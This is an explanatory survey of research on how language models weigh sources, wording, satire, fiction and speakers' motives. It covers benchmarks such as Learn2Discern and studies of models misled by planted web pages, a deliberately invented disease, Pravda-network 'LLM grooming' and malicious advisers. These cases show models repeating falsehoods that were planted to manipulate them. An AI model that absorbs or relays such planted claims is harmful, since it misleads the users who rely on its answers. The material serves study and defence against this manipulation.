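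As in the AllSides experiment, telling the models to disregard the source had almost no effect. A prompt stating that the web address had "no relation whatsoever" to the price changed the results by about one point at most. Telling the models that the less favoured shop was usually cheap lowered their preference for the other shop by 7 to 23 points. This works only if the prompt's writer already knows which source the model undervalues, and it would work just as well if the shop weren't cheap.

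## Do models change their answers by the right amount?

Most models that researchers have tested don't change their answers by the right amount. In one test, 13 models changed their answers about as much for an unreliable news site as for a reliable one, and they often replaced a correct answer with a false one. At least one recent model does much better when the prompt states a source's reliability in numbers.

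A model that always picks the better of two sources can still trust both too much. If its trust is calibrated, it changes its answer by an amount that matches the strength of the evidence. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9 should move the model much further than one with a ratio of 1.5. The model should also keep a correct answer it has good reason to hold when a weak source falsely contradicts it.

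### The Learn2Discern benchmark

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* introduces Learn2Discern, a set of 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Nearly half come from two existing collections of trivia and common knowledge. Another 2,000 are about American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics, and most of these are too obscure for a model to have memorised. One example is what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The other 248 are real search queries.

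The researchers asked a model a question and recorded its answer, P1. They then told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, asked "What do you think now?", and recorded the new answer, P2. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites were divided equally among the six combinations of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. The researchers invented the attributions and varied the claim's accuracy independently of the site's reliability. They ran nearly 670,000 trials.

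Write T for the true answer and C for the claim. The bars here mean the distance between two numbers:

update size = |P1 − P2|

improvement I = |P1 − T| − |C − T|

Suppose a model answers 100 when the truth is 80, an error of 20. A claim of 80 has no error, so I = 20 − 0 = 20. A claim of 160 is off by 80, so I = 20 − 80 = −60. The model should change its answer a lot in response to the claim of 80 and keep its answer in response to the claim of 160.

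Source discernment is the rank correlation between the update size and the site's reliability. It is 1 if the update size always rises with reliability, and 0 if there is no relation. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the update size and I. Correct defence is how often a model with the right answer keeps it when given a false claim.

Zero is a misleading baseline for truth discernment. In the example, the five possible claims are about 27, 40, 80, 160 and 240. A gullible model that moved its answer halfway towards every claim would move furthest for 240, the worst claim, and least for 80, the true one. It would score about −0.8 across the five. So a model whose first answers are fairly good has to resist far-fetched figures to some extent even to score near zero.

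### Reliability hardly mattered

The table shows nine of the 13 models.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
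| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |

No model scored above 0.06 for source discernment. The researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same figure but different sites. The more reliable site produced the bigger update 51 or 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This measure is somewhat insensitive because it counts a tie as half a win, and models kept their first answer in nearly half of all trials.

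Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. But both effects are tiny, and even popularity accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in the ranks, so these models hardly defer to famous websites.

Models began with the right answer in 36.5 percent of trials and changed it in more than a fifth of those. When they began with a wrong answer, they moved further from the truth slightly more often than closer to it (22.1 against 21.3 percent of all trials). Most of the claims in the test were false, probably a higher share than an ordinary search would return.

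The researchers conclude that newer and larger models are better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. In all four comparisons of an older model with its successor, truth discernment rose by 0.12 to 0.16. Source discernment improved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, but GPT-5 lost most of that gain. The evidence on size is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had better source discernment than their smaller versions, though by less than 0.03. The larger Qwen model was worse at truth discernment than the smaller one.

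Models also made the best use of outside claims on the sets of questions they already answered well, so a search tool may help less where a model knows less. The models' answers were far more accurate for the mostly rich countries of the OECD than for the rest of the world.

The models' answers might be reasonable if the prompt sounds like hearsay, since the site may never have given the figure. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web and verified the claim, or presented the claim as a search result. Neither change significantly affected source discernment.

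The models failed partly because they knew too little about the sites. Their ratings of each site had a correlation of only 0.41 with the professional scores when they were prompted to give them. They also only partly applied their own ratings, as described in the last section.

### Four prompts

The researchers tried four additions to the second question.

| Instruction | Effect compared with the plain question |
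|---|---|
| Think step by step | Better on two measures of truth |
| Rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then update accordingly | Better source discernment |
| Treat the first answer as a prior and weigh the new evidence by the site's reliability | Better source discernment, but worse truth discernment |
| Decide whether the first answer was correct before changing it | More correct answers kept |

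The prompt that asked for a rating raised source discernment to 0.089, a weak result given that it told models to update "significantly" for highly reliable sources and "minimally" for less reliable ones. The Bayesian prompt named the right method, but models evidently didn't carry it out. It made them update too much in general, so they gave up more correct answers.

### What users say they want

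The researchers also surveyed 299 American chatbot users, with quotas to match the population by age and sex. Respondents rated their agreement with three principles on a nine-point scale. Ninety-three percent agreed that a chatbot should update more for claims that bring it closer to the truth, and 84 percent agreed that it shouldn't abandon a correct answer. Ninety-six percent agreed that it should update more for reliable sources, but this figure covers only the 144 people in the second round, because an example in the first round had a wording flaw. Between 74 and 88 percent said they would trust a chatbot less if it broke one of the principles.

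The examples made agreement easy because participants knew the right answer, which is information a chatbot lacks. In one example, a chatbot correctly says New York has 62 counties and is then shown a source that says 72. Suppose the chatbot gives its answer a 60 percent probability, and a source with a likelihood ratio of 9 supports the only alternative. The odds on its answer fall from 3:2 to 1:6, a probability of about 14 percent, so it should switch even if its answer was right. A model that never switched in such cases would score perfectly on correct defence but would fail to learn from good sources.

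### What the design leaves out

A single number doesn't show the model's confidence. If the model gives a newspaper's figure a 70 percent chance of being right, it may be sensible to adopt the figure completely while remaining unsure of it. The update would be the same size for a newspaper that is 95 percent reliable, so Learn2Discern can't distinguish the two cases. Moving partway toward a source's figure makes sense for an estimate, such as the average depth of the ocean, but makes less sense for a count, such as the number of counties in a state.

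The reliability scores combine several rating lists that broadly agree, so the result doesn't depend on one organisation's judgement. But they rate each news site as a whole, and a site that distorts politics may still copy a census figure correctly. The gap in reliability that a sensible reader would allow for on these questions could therefore be smaller than the scores imply, though it would hardly be zero.

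Each trial was also a single exchange, so the model couldn't look up the site or learn from its earlier mistakes. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The results are good evidence of how models up to 2025 responded to a bare attribution, but weaker evidence of how a current model that can search would respond.

### When the prompt states the reliability

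Researchers can remove doubt about what a model knows by telling it how accurate the source is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, and also measured confidence directly, from the probabilities that a model gave to each of two answers. The questions asked for the latitude of a city. After the model answered, a second prompt reported the choice of a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent.

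Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its mind more often when the adviser was more accurate. But when the adviser disagreed with it, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required. When the adviser agreed, the change was only about 10 percent too large. An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin toss. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, the model switched its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 77 percent.

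Those figures come from trials that hid the model's first answer from it. When the answer was visible, the model switched after 39 percent of disagreements, compared with 85 percent when it was hidden. Seeing its first answer made the model more confident in it, although it had no new evidence. The same model can therefore look stubborn or easily led, as GPT-4o did, depending on whether the prompt shows its first answer.

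The two small models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, which followed even sources no better than chance, responded little to stated accuracy across its whole range. For a question with four options and a source that is right with probability r, Bayes' rule says:

change in log-odds = log(3r / (1 − r))

Raising r from 5 to 95 percent should multiply the odds on the source's answer by 361, but it multiplied them by only about 4.3 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models did move away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use evidence against an answer when the prompt stated it plainly. They didn't infer such evidence from a low accuracy figure.

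The right amount of change also depends on the listener. A source that is right 80 percent of the time is a great help to a model that is right half the time, but a model that is right 95 percent of the time would do worse by copying it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, prove that no rule based on the source alone is best when listeners differ enough in competence. They describe a model's response to a proposed answer as follows:

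final odds = (initial odds)^w × strength of the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, w, the exponent on a model's prior odds, is 1. In nine models working on arithmetic, it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own earlier judgement too little weight. Suppose a model considers its own answer nine times as likely as another, and a calculator then reports the other. If w is 0.5, the model behaves as though the initial odds were only 3 to 1. It then changes its answer if the calculator's report favours the other answer by more than 3 to 1, whereas Bayes' rule would require more than 9 to 1.

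In separate trials, Kawada and Kellis also asked models to check a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer shown. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers they had rejected when checking. Similarly, in *The SMeL Test*, Gemini identified a document as fan fiction but still used its claims.

Newer models can do better. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result or pay for a backup. The prompt states the probabilities and costs, so the best choice can be calculated. The table shows how often each model made all three decisions correctly.

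| Model | All three decisions correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% |

The weaker models often responded in the right direction but too strongly. In one scenario, the cheapest policy is to keep a partner's basic contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. In 32 scenarios where testing the partner cost more than it was worth, Gemini bought the test 26 times and Sonnet 29 times.

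GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a language model can make nearly optimal decisions when it is told how reliable a source is. It doesn't show that the model would do as well if given only a newspaper's name. The model would then also have to estimate the newspaper's reliability, and use that estimate even when the prompt doesn't focus on reliability.

### How the wording of a claim moves a model

Users often give a model information without naming a source. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether wording alone affects what a model accepts. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood, such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways, producing 65,778 statements. They tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, but excluded two from the analysis because those models knew too few of the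 facts.

After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. Du and colleagues counted it as persuaded only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. They used only facts the model had gotten right beforehand.

Averaged across models, six wordings were more persuasive than chance would explain: talking as if to a child, giving a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, citing an authority, asking the model to suppose the claim is true, and emotional appeals. Four were significantly less persuasive: counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes..."), hedges such as "might be", and questions. Adding "definitely" made no significant difference.

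Some of these changes are reasonable. A reference book is better evidence than somebody's brother's word, and a speaker who says "might" is admitting doubt. A model that goes along with "suppose" may just be imagining what it was asked to imagine. But a command or a babyish tone adds no evidence. The effect of formal language is similar to what Li and colleagues found in training, where models favoured biographies written like newspaper articles over those written like novels.

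Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted fewer falsehoods than smaller ones. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions also generally accepted fewer than the versions without that training, although the tuned Qwen3 8B accepted 18.1 percent more. Every statement in the test was false, so a model that ignored its users completely would have scored perfectly. The results show which wordings affect a model's answers, but not whether the model would give them proper weight when the user was right.

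A model can also fail by correcting a user when it only needs to acknowledge what the user thinks. If someone says "I believe that X" and asks whether they believe X, the answer is yes even if X is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) cites earlier work in which even capable models were less likely to confirm a belief when it was false, and examines whether they were answering whether X is true instead. A model that weighs testimony well has to keep the two questions separate, because it can be certain that the user believes X when it is uncertain whether X is true.

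## Do models take satire, fiction and planted stories at face value on the web?

AI assistants sometimes repeat satire and invented stories as fact, most often when a search finds little else on the subject. Gemini has answered a serious news question by quoting a French comedy segment, and chatbots have suggested a made-up disease as a cause of red eyelids.

An answer like this can go wrong in search, in recognition or in use. In a search failure, the assistant never receives a good source, because none exists or the search program missed it. In a recognition failure, the model has the text but misjudges what kind of text it is. In a use failure, the model could identify the text as satire or fiction if asked, but repeats its claims anyway, as Gemini did with fan fiction in *The SMeL Test*. The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, so telling the failures apart requires extra evidence.

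### Recognising satire and fiction

Researchers were training software to detect satire well before chatbots became popular. *WISE* (2025) describes a collection of 283 fake news articles and 203 satirical ones. Earlier classifiers typically scored between the mid-70s and low 80s on it, compared with 58 percent for calling every article fake.

General-purpose language models can do worse than that when they see only a single sentence. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested them on sentences that mix languages. The table shows the accuracy of five models. Those whose names begin with "Ro" are adapted to Romanian.

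| Model | Plain question | Reasoning step by step | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.4% | 63.6% | 73.9% |
| RoGemma 2 9B | 56.9% | 62.1% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 43.0% | 67.7% |
| RoMistral 7B | 35.0% | 44.2% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped only a little in most cases, but fine-tuning brought even the weakest model close to the best. The fine-tuned models may have learned general signs of satire, or just the habits of the writers in this collection, which wouldn't help them recognize satire from another site. All five models are far weaker than the best current ones.

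Labelling a text as satire is easier than understanding it. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) tests models on 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical site. They have to identify the real person, event or phenomenon each article mocks and explain how the joke works. One kind of prompt treats the article as written by an unreliable narrator, so the model describes what the narrator claims separately from what the author means. A model has to make this distinction to avoid repeating a joke as fact, and it can then still learn what the author finds ridiculous.

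Models can recognise requests for fiction very well. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini sorted about 573,000 English-language chatbot conversations by whether the user had requested fiction. In a sample of 300 that the researchers labelled by hand, the model was right about 97 percent of the conversations it had classified as requests for fiction.

Fiction is harder to recognize on a web page than in a conversation, because no request for a story comes before it. It is also rarer. About 34 percent of the conversations were requests for fiction, but creative writing made up only 1.9 percent of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted. If o4-mini made mistakes at the same rates on that corpus, only about 55 percent of the texts it labeled fiction would actually be fiction, because there would be so much more non-fiction to mislabel.

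### Signs of a joke, and how they disappear

A reader can recognise satire by its style, its absurdity or the name of the outlet, but style is a poor guide when the humour is dry. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) tested how well older, smaller language models could grade the satire in a comment on a three-level scale, and the models were right only 30 to 42 percent of the time. One comment joked that nudity "is the new immunity booster". The dataset labelled it at the highest level of satire, but a model chose the lowest, possibly because the mockery was indirect.

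A text's topic can also mislead a model. If most of the satire it has seen is about politics, it may miss a satirical story about spring water. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) tries to prevent this with prompts that tell the model to ignore the topic and judge the text by features such as the complexity of its language.

Absurdity is a strong sign for anyone who knows enough about the world, but a satirical story can have a perfectly plausible plot.

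The outlet's name is the clearest sign that a story is satire and the easiest to lose. People can leave it out when they retell a joke from *The Onion* or copy the text to another website.

### Rocks, glue and a comedy programme

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, machine-written answers at the top of its search results. When users asked how many rocks to eat, the feature recommended at least one small rock a day and attributed the advice to "geologists at UC Berkeley". The Journal (2024) reported that the text came from a satirical *Onion* article that another website had copied.

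In *AI Overviews*, a post explaining the errors, Google noted that a satirical article about eating rocks had been republished on the site of a geological software provider, one of the only sites that discussed the subject. Google called this a data void, meaning that there was little good material on the subject online. The advice to put glue on pizza came from a discussion forum, where sarcasm is common.

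Google explained the error as a search failure, but the model also either failed to recognize the satire or failed to take it into account in its answer. The copied article suggested hiding rocks in ice cream, so the joke was obvious even without *The Onion*'s name. Google said it had worked quickly to fix such errors.

Later tests of other assistants found fewer errors, but still many. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) worked with the BBC and 21 other public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of four assistants 30 news questions, each beginning with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

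| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Most of the sourcing problems the EBU describes are about attribution, such as a link to a page that doesn't support the claim, or no link at all, so these figures don't measure how often an assistant believed a bad source. Gemini gave no direct link in 42 percent of its answers.

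The report does include cases of satire. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer quoted a satirical radio segment, "Charline Explodes the Facts", including its crude joke about Musk's right arm. The answer linked to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of this.

The outlet's name was misleading here because Radio France is a trustworthy broadcaster that also makes comedy. A model that judges an outlet as a whole will treat its jokes as no less reliable than its news bulletins. The request to use Radio France's material had also narrowed the choice of sources. But Gemini had the segment's title and tone as clues, so a poor search can't fully explain the answer.

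Perplexity's error was harder to avoid. When Radio France asked it why people hate Tesla, the answer drew on a satirical column to claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility. The claim is exaggerated but not absurd, and readers had no way to know it came from a humorist.

Single examples can't show how common such mistakes are. The BBC's own tests suggest that assistants have improved at a related task, separating opinion from fact. The share of answers with a significant problem in this area fell from 12 percent in December 2024 to 3 percent in mid-2025. Several newer versions of the assistants tested in 2025 have since been released.

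### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to find out whether chatbots would accept false information written to look credible at first glance. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes inventing bixonimania, an eyelid condition that she linked to screen use. She mentioned it in a few blog posts and put papers about it online as preprints, which have not yet passed peer review.

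She also filled the papers with clues. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. She even wrote in the methods section that the entire paper was made up.

When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids to chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had rejected the usual explanations and said that she spent a lot of time at a screen.

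The experiment went further than Osmanovic Thunström had planned when a paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited the preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She thinks this made the disease look more real to the models. A model that read only the journal article would also get the claim from a respectable source without the preprint's warning signs, such as its mention of the Starship Enterprise.

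She designed the experiment to show how claims enter training data, but chatbots can also search the web, and it's impossible to tell from their answers alone whether the claim came from training or a search. If it came from a search, the model may have seen only a title and summary. If it came from training, the confession in the methods section was much like the warnings Slocum and colleagues put on their false documents. Those warnings usually failed to stop a model from absorbing a plausible claim.

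### False advice in a doctor's note

Format can make a model more likely to accept a medical falsehood, even when the whole text is in the prompt. Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The false claims appeared in hospital discharge notes, simulated case descriptions and social media posts.

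Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that models accepted false medical information about 32 percent of the time overall and almost 47 percent when it appeared in discharge notes. Social media conversations misled them less often, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, told HealthExec in *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

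A model can reasonably trust a hospital note more than a forum post, but if it knows some medicine, it should also consider how likely the advice is to be right based on that knowledge. Suppose that before reading the note, the model gives a recommendation a one in a thousand chance of being right, and that a doctor would be 50 times as likely to write it if it were right as if it were wrong. After reading the note, the model should still give the recommendation only about a 5 percent chance of being right.

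Format may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers took the falsehoods from different places. The models' training data may contain many corrections of a myth that circulates on social media, but it has none for a single altered instruction in a discharge note. Putting each false claim into both formats would isolate the effect of the format.

### Filling an empty subject

One web page can be enough to change an assistant's answer if nobody else has written about the subject. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (February 2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described posting an article on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The article took 20 minutes to write and cited a made-up South Dakota championship. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not, according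 to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for the subject, so Germain's article had no competition. This was partly a search failure, since no honest page on the contest could exist. But an assistant could have treated the lack of other sources as evidence against the article.

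Suppose a page reporting a contest has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability that the contest was real from 10 to 50 percent. If the contest were real, someone else would have reported it 90 percent of the time, and if it were invented, only 10 percent. Finding no other report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9, which brings the probability back down to 10 percent. Historians reason the same way when they doubt a supposedly ancient charter because nobody quoted it for centuries.

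A lack of coverage is informative only if other people would probably have written about the subject. Perplexity misused this kind of reasoning in the EBU study. It found nothing about Musk's gesture on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and treated that one outlet's lack of coverage as a denial, concluding that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made a Nazi salute.

### Propaganda networks

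Governments can exploit the same weakness on a much larger scale. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network in March 2025 and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 percent of their answers. It warned of "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with false claims so that language models absorb them in training or find them in searches.

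Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5 percent.

They argue that assistants cite the Pravda network mainly because of data voids. If flooding the web worked in general, assistants would cite Pravda sites for all kinds of claims, but they did so only for narrow ones.

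| Kind of prompt | Answers | Answers that referred to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Only four of these 34 answers used a Pravda link to support the claim. About two-thirds of the others either warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation outlets and campaigns, although only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The remaining third presented the network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports". Those answers are failures of recognition or use, because the assistants had found the sites and could have told users what they were.

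Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. These are good reasons to doubt that 33 percent reflects ordinary use. But 13 prompts on one day can't establish a general rate either, and the two studies tested different sets of chatbots.

The table is good evidence that many copies of a story don't outweigh extensive reporting by better outlets, at least in search results. It doesn't rule out grooming, because a propagandist can choose subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create these data voids on purpose. Lawfare describes a related tactic, repeating a distinctive phrase across fringe sites until a search for it returns mostly the propagandists' own material. The test is also weak evidence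 about what future models will learn in training, where Krestnikov's results suggest that a consistent falsehood is harder to reject than scattered errors.

Other governments may be trying similar methods. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a *Guardian* investigation, published in August 2026, into an Israeli-funded website posing as an American think tank. In nine days the site published about a hundred "reports" totalling more than half a million words. The format would be well suited to influencing chatbots if models favour institutional writing, as the medical study suggests, but the amount of text isn't evidence that any chatbot changed its answers.

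Data voids can't explain every recent failure. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some answers contained misinformation even after the charity had published articles on those claims, so at least one reliable page was available. The search may have missed that page, or the model may have received it but relied on another. Researchers could find out which happened by saving the pages the assistant retrieved, then asking the same model to classify each page by type of source and choose which to rely on.

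## Do models allow for a speaker's motives?

Language models can allow for a speaker's motives when the prompt states them plainly. They do so much less consistently with real advertisements, and a persuasive adviser who wants a model to fail can mislead even models released in 2026.

Even a competent speaker can mislead. A dermatologist paid by the maker of a skin cream may know far more about it than any patient and still recommend it to people who would do better with a cheaper one.

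### What a paid recommendation is worth

A listener can allow for a speaker's motives by working out what the speaker would say in each possible case. Suppose an adviser knows which of two credit cards, A or B, is better for a customer. The better card is worth 4 units more to the customer, and the adviser earns a bonus if the customer takes card A.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model from psychology in which the speaker considers both people's gains:

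joint reward = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence. It is 1 for someone who cares only about the listener and 0 for someone who cares only about themselves. The speaker is more likely to make a recommendation if its joint reward is higher. With two cards, this can be written as

P(recommends A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

where D is the joint reward from card A minus the joint reward from card B. If λ is 0.5 and the bonus is 4 units, D is 2 + 2 = 4 when A is the better card and −2 + 2 = 0 when B is. The adviser then recommends A 98 percent of the time when it is better and 50 percent of the time when it is worse. The last column of the table is for a customer who began by thinking the two cards equally likely to be better.

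| Bonus for card A | Recommends A when A is better | Recommends A when B is better | Probability that A is better, given the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 95% | 51% |

The adviser is equally well informed in every row, so only the bonus changes how strong the recommendation is as evidence. If the adviser with the 4-unit bonus gives up the money by recommending card B, the probability that B is better rises to 97 percent, which makes the recommendation stronger evidence than one from an adviser with no bonus. The bonus matters less when the adviser is benevolent. For a close friend with λ at 0.9, a 4-unit bonus lowers the probability only from 97 to 96 percent.

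In this model, an adviser's self-interest never turns a recommendation into evidence against the card. An adviser who cares even slightly about the customer is a little more likely to recommend A when A is better, and advice from an adviser who doesn't care at all is uninformative. A listener should conclude the opposite of what a speaker says only when the speaker gains from the listener's loss, like the puppet that won a sticker if the child failed.

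### Experiments with stated incentives

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to give them. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The second player saw a harder version of each picture, then either received the first player's advice, which could be dishonest, or "spied" on the first player's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both shifted their estimates further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. Both models also shifted further when the players shared their winnings than when they competed.

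Asking the models to reason step by step made them rely more on both advice and spied answers. In three of four conditions, they moved more than 60 percent of the way to the other player's number. People moved 34 percent of the way towards advice and 37 percent towards spied answers.

The next experiment varied who was speaking and what they stood to gain. In one scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signed up. Two similar scenarios involved estate agents on commission and doctors who took payments from a drug company. None of these speakers had a track record, so the models had to judge them by motive alone, which most of the seven-year-olds in the puppet experiment failed to do.

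Each language model rated the offer, how much the speaker would value the payment, and how much the speaker cared about the listener. Wu and colleagues put the last two ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's rating of the offer. They also compared the language models' ratings with people's.

| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
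|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the larger models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when DeepSeek-R1 was the listener but −0.14 when it was advising a user. These were early reasoning models, so the result may not apply to current ones.

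A high correlation shows that a model lowers its ratings for the right speakers, but not that it lowers them by the right amount. The test also made motives hard to miss, because the model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in a single conversation and almost nothing else changed between questions.

### Real advertisements

Real advertisements contain much more than a name and a sum of money. Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsor messages from YouTube videos and removed the brand names, so that what a model had already learned about a product wouldn't affect its answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

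The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, but only to 0.31 at most. Even with that sentence, the models did better on short messages. In one condition, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of messages and zero for the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material in longer messages distracts models from the speaker's motives.

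These results don't show that the models believed the advertisements. A model could rate every sponsored product as mediocre and still have a correlation near zero. Correlations also shrink when there is less variation to explain, and the 300 paid endorsements probably differ less from one another in motive than a stranger earning $1,000 differs from a partner earning nothing. The models' ratings may also have reasonably reflected how well a presenter seemed to know the product, which the rational model leaves out.

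### Advisers who want the model to fail

Robinson and colleagues tested six models released in 2026 on tasks where bad advice does damage. The models had to find a safe download of a video game demo among links to viruses and scams, choose the best of four second-hand deals, or decide which of four proposed changes they could safely add to a program. Each model worked alone, with an honest adviser or with a malicious one. In the deals task, for example, a malicious adviser praised a classic convertible for costing half as much as its rivals, while an honest one warned that the price was suspiciously low.

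The score without an adviser measures a model's ability at the task. A vigilant model should score higher than that with honest advice and not much lower with malicious advice, while a model that ignored its adviser would score the same in all three conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the advice, so differences between the models don't come from how persuasive their advisers were. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over the three tasks.

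| Model | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |

How well a model solved problems alone was a poor predictor of how well it resisted malicious advice. Gemini and DeepSeek did almost equally well alone, but Gemini solved nearly twice as many problems as DeepSeek when the adviser was malicious. Opus gained only 3 points from honest advice and still lost 42 points from malicious advice. The problem sets were small, so these differences between models are uncertain, but every model did much worse with malicious advice.

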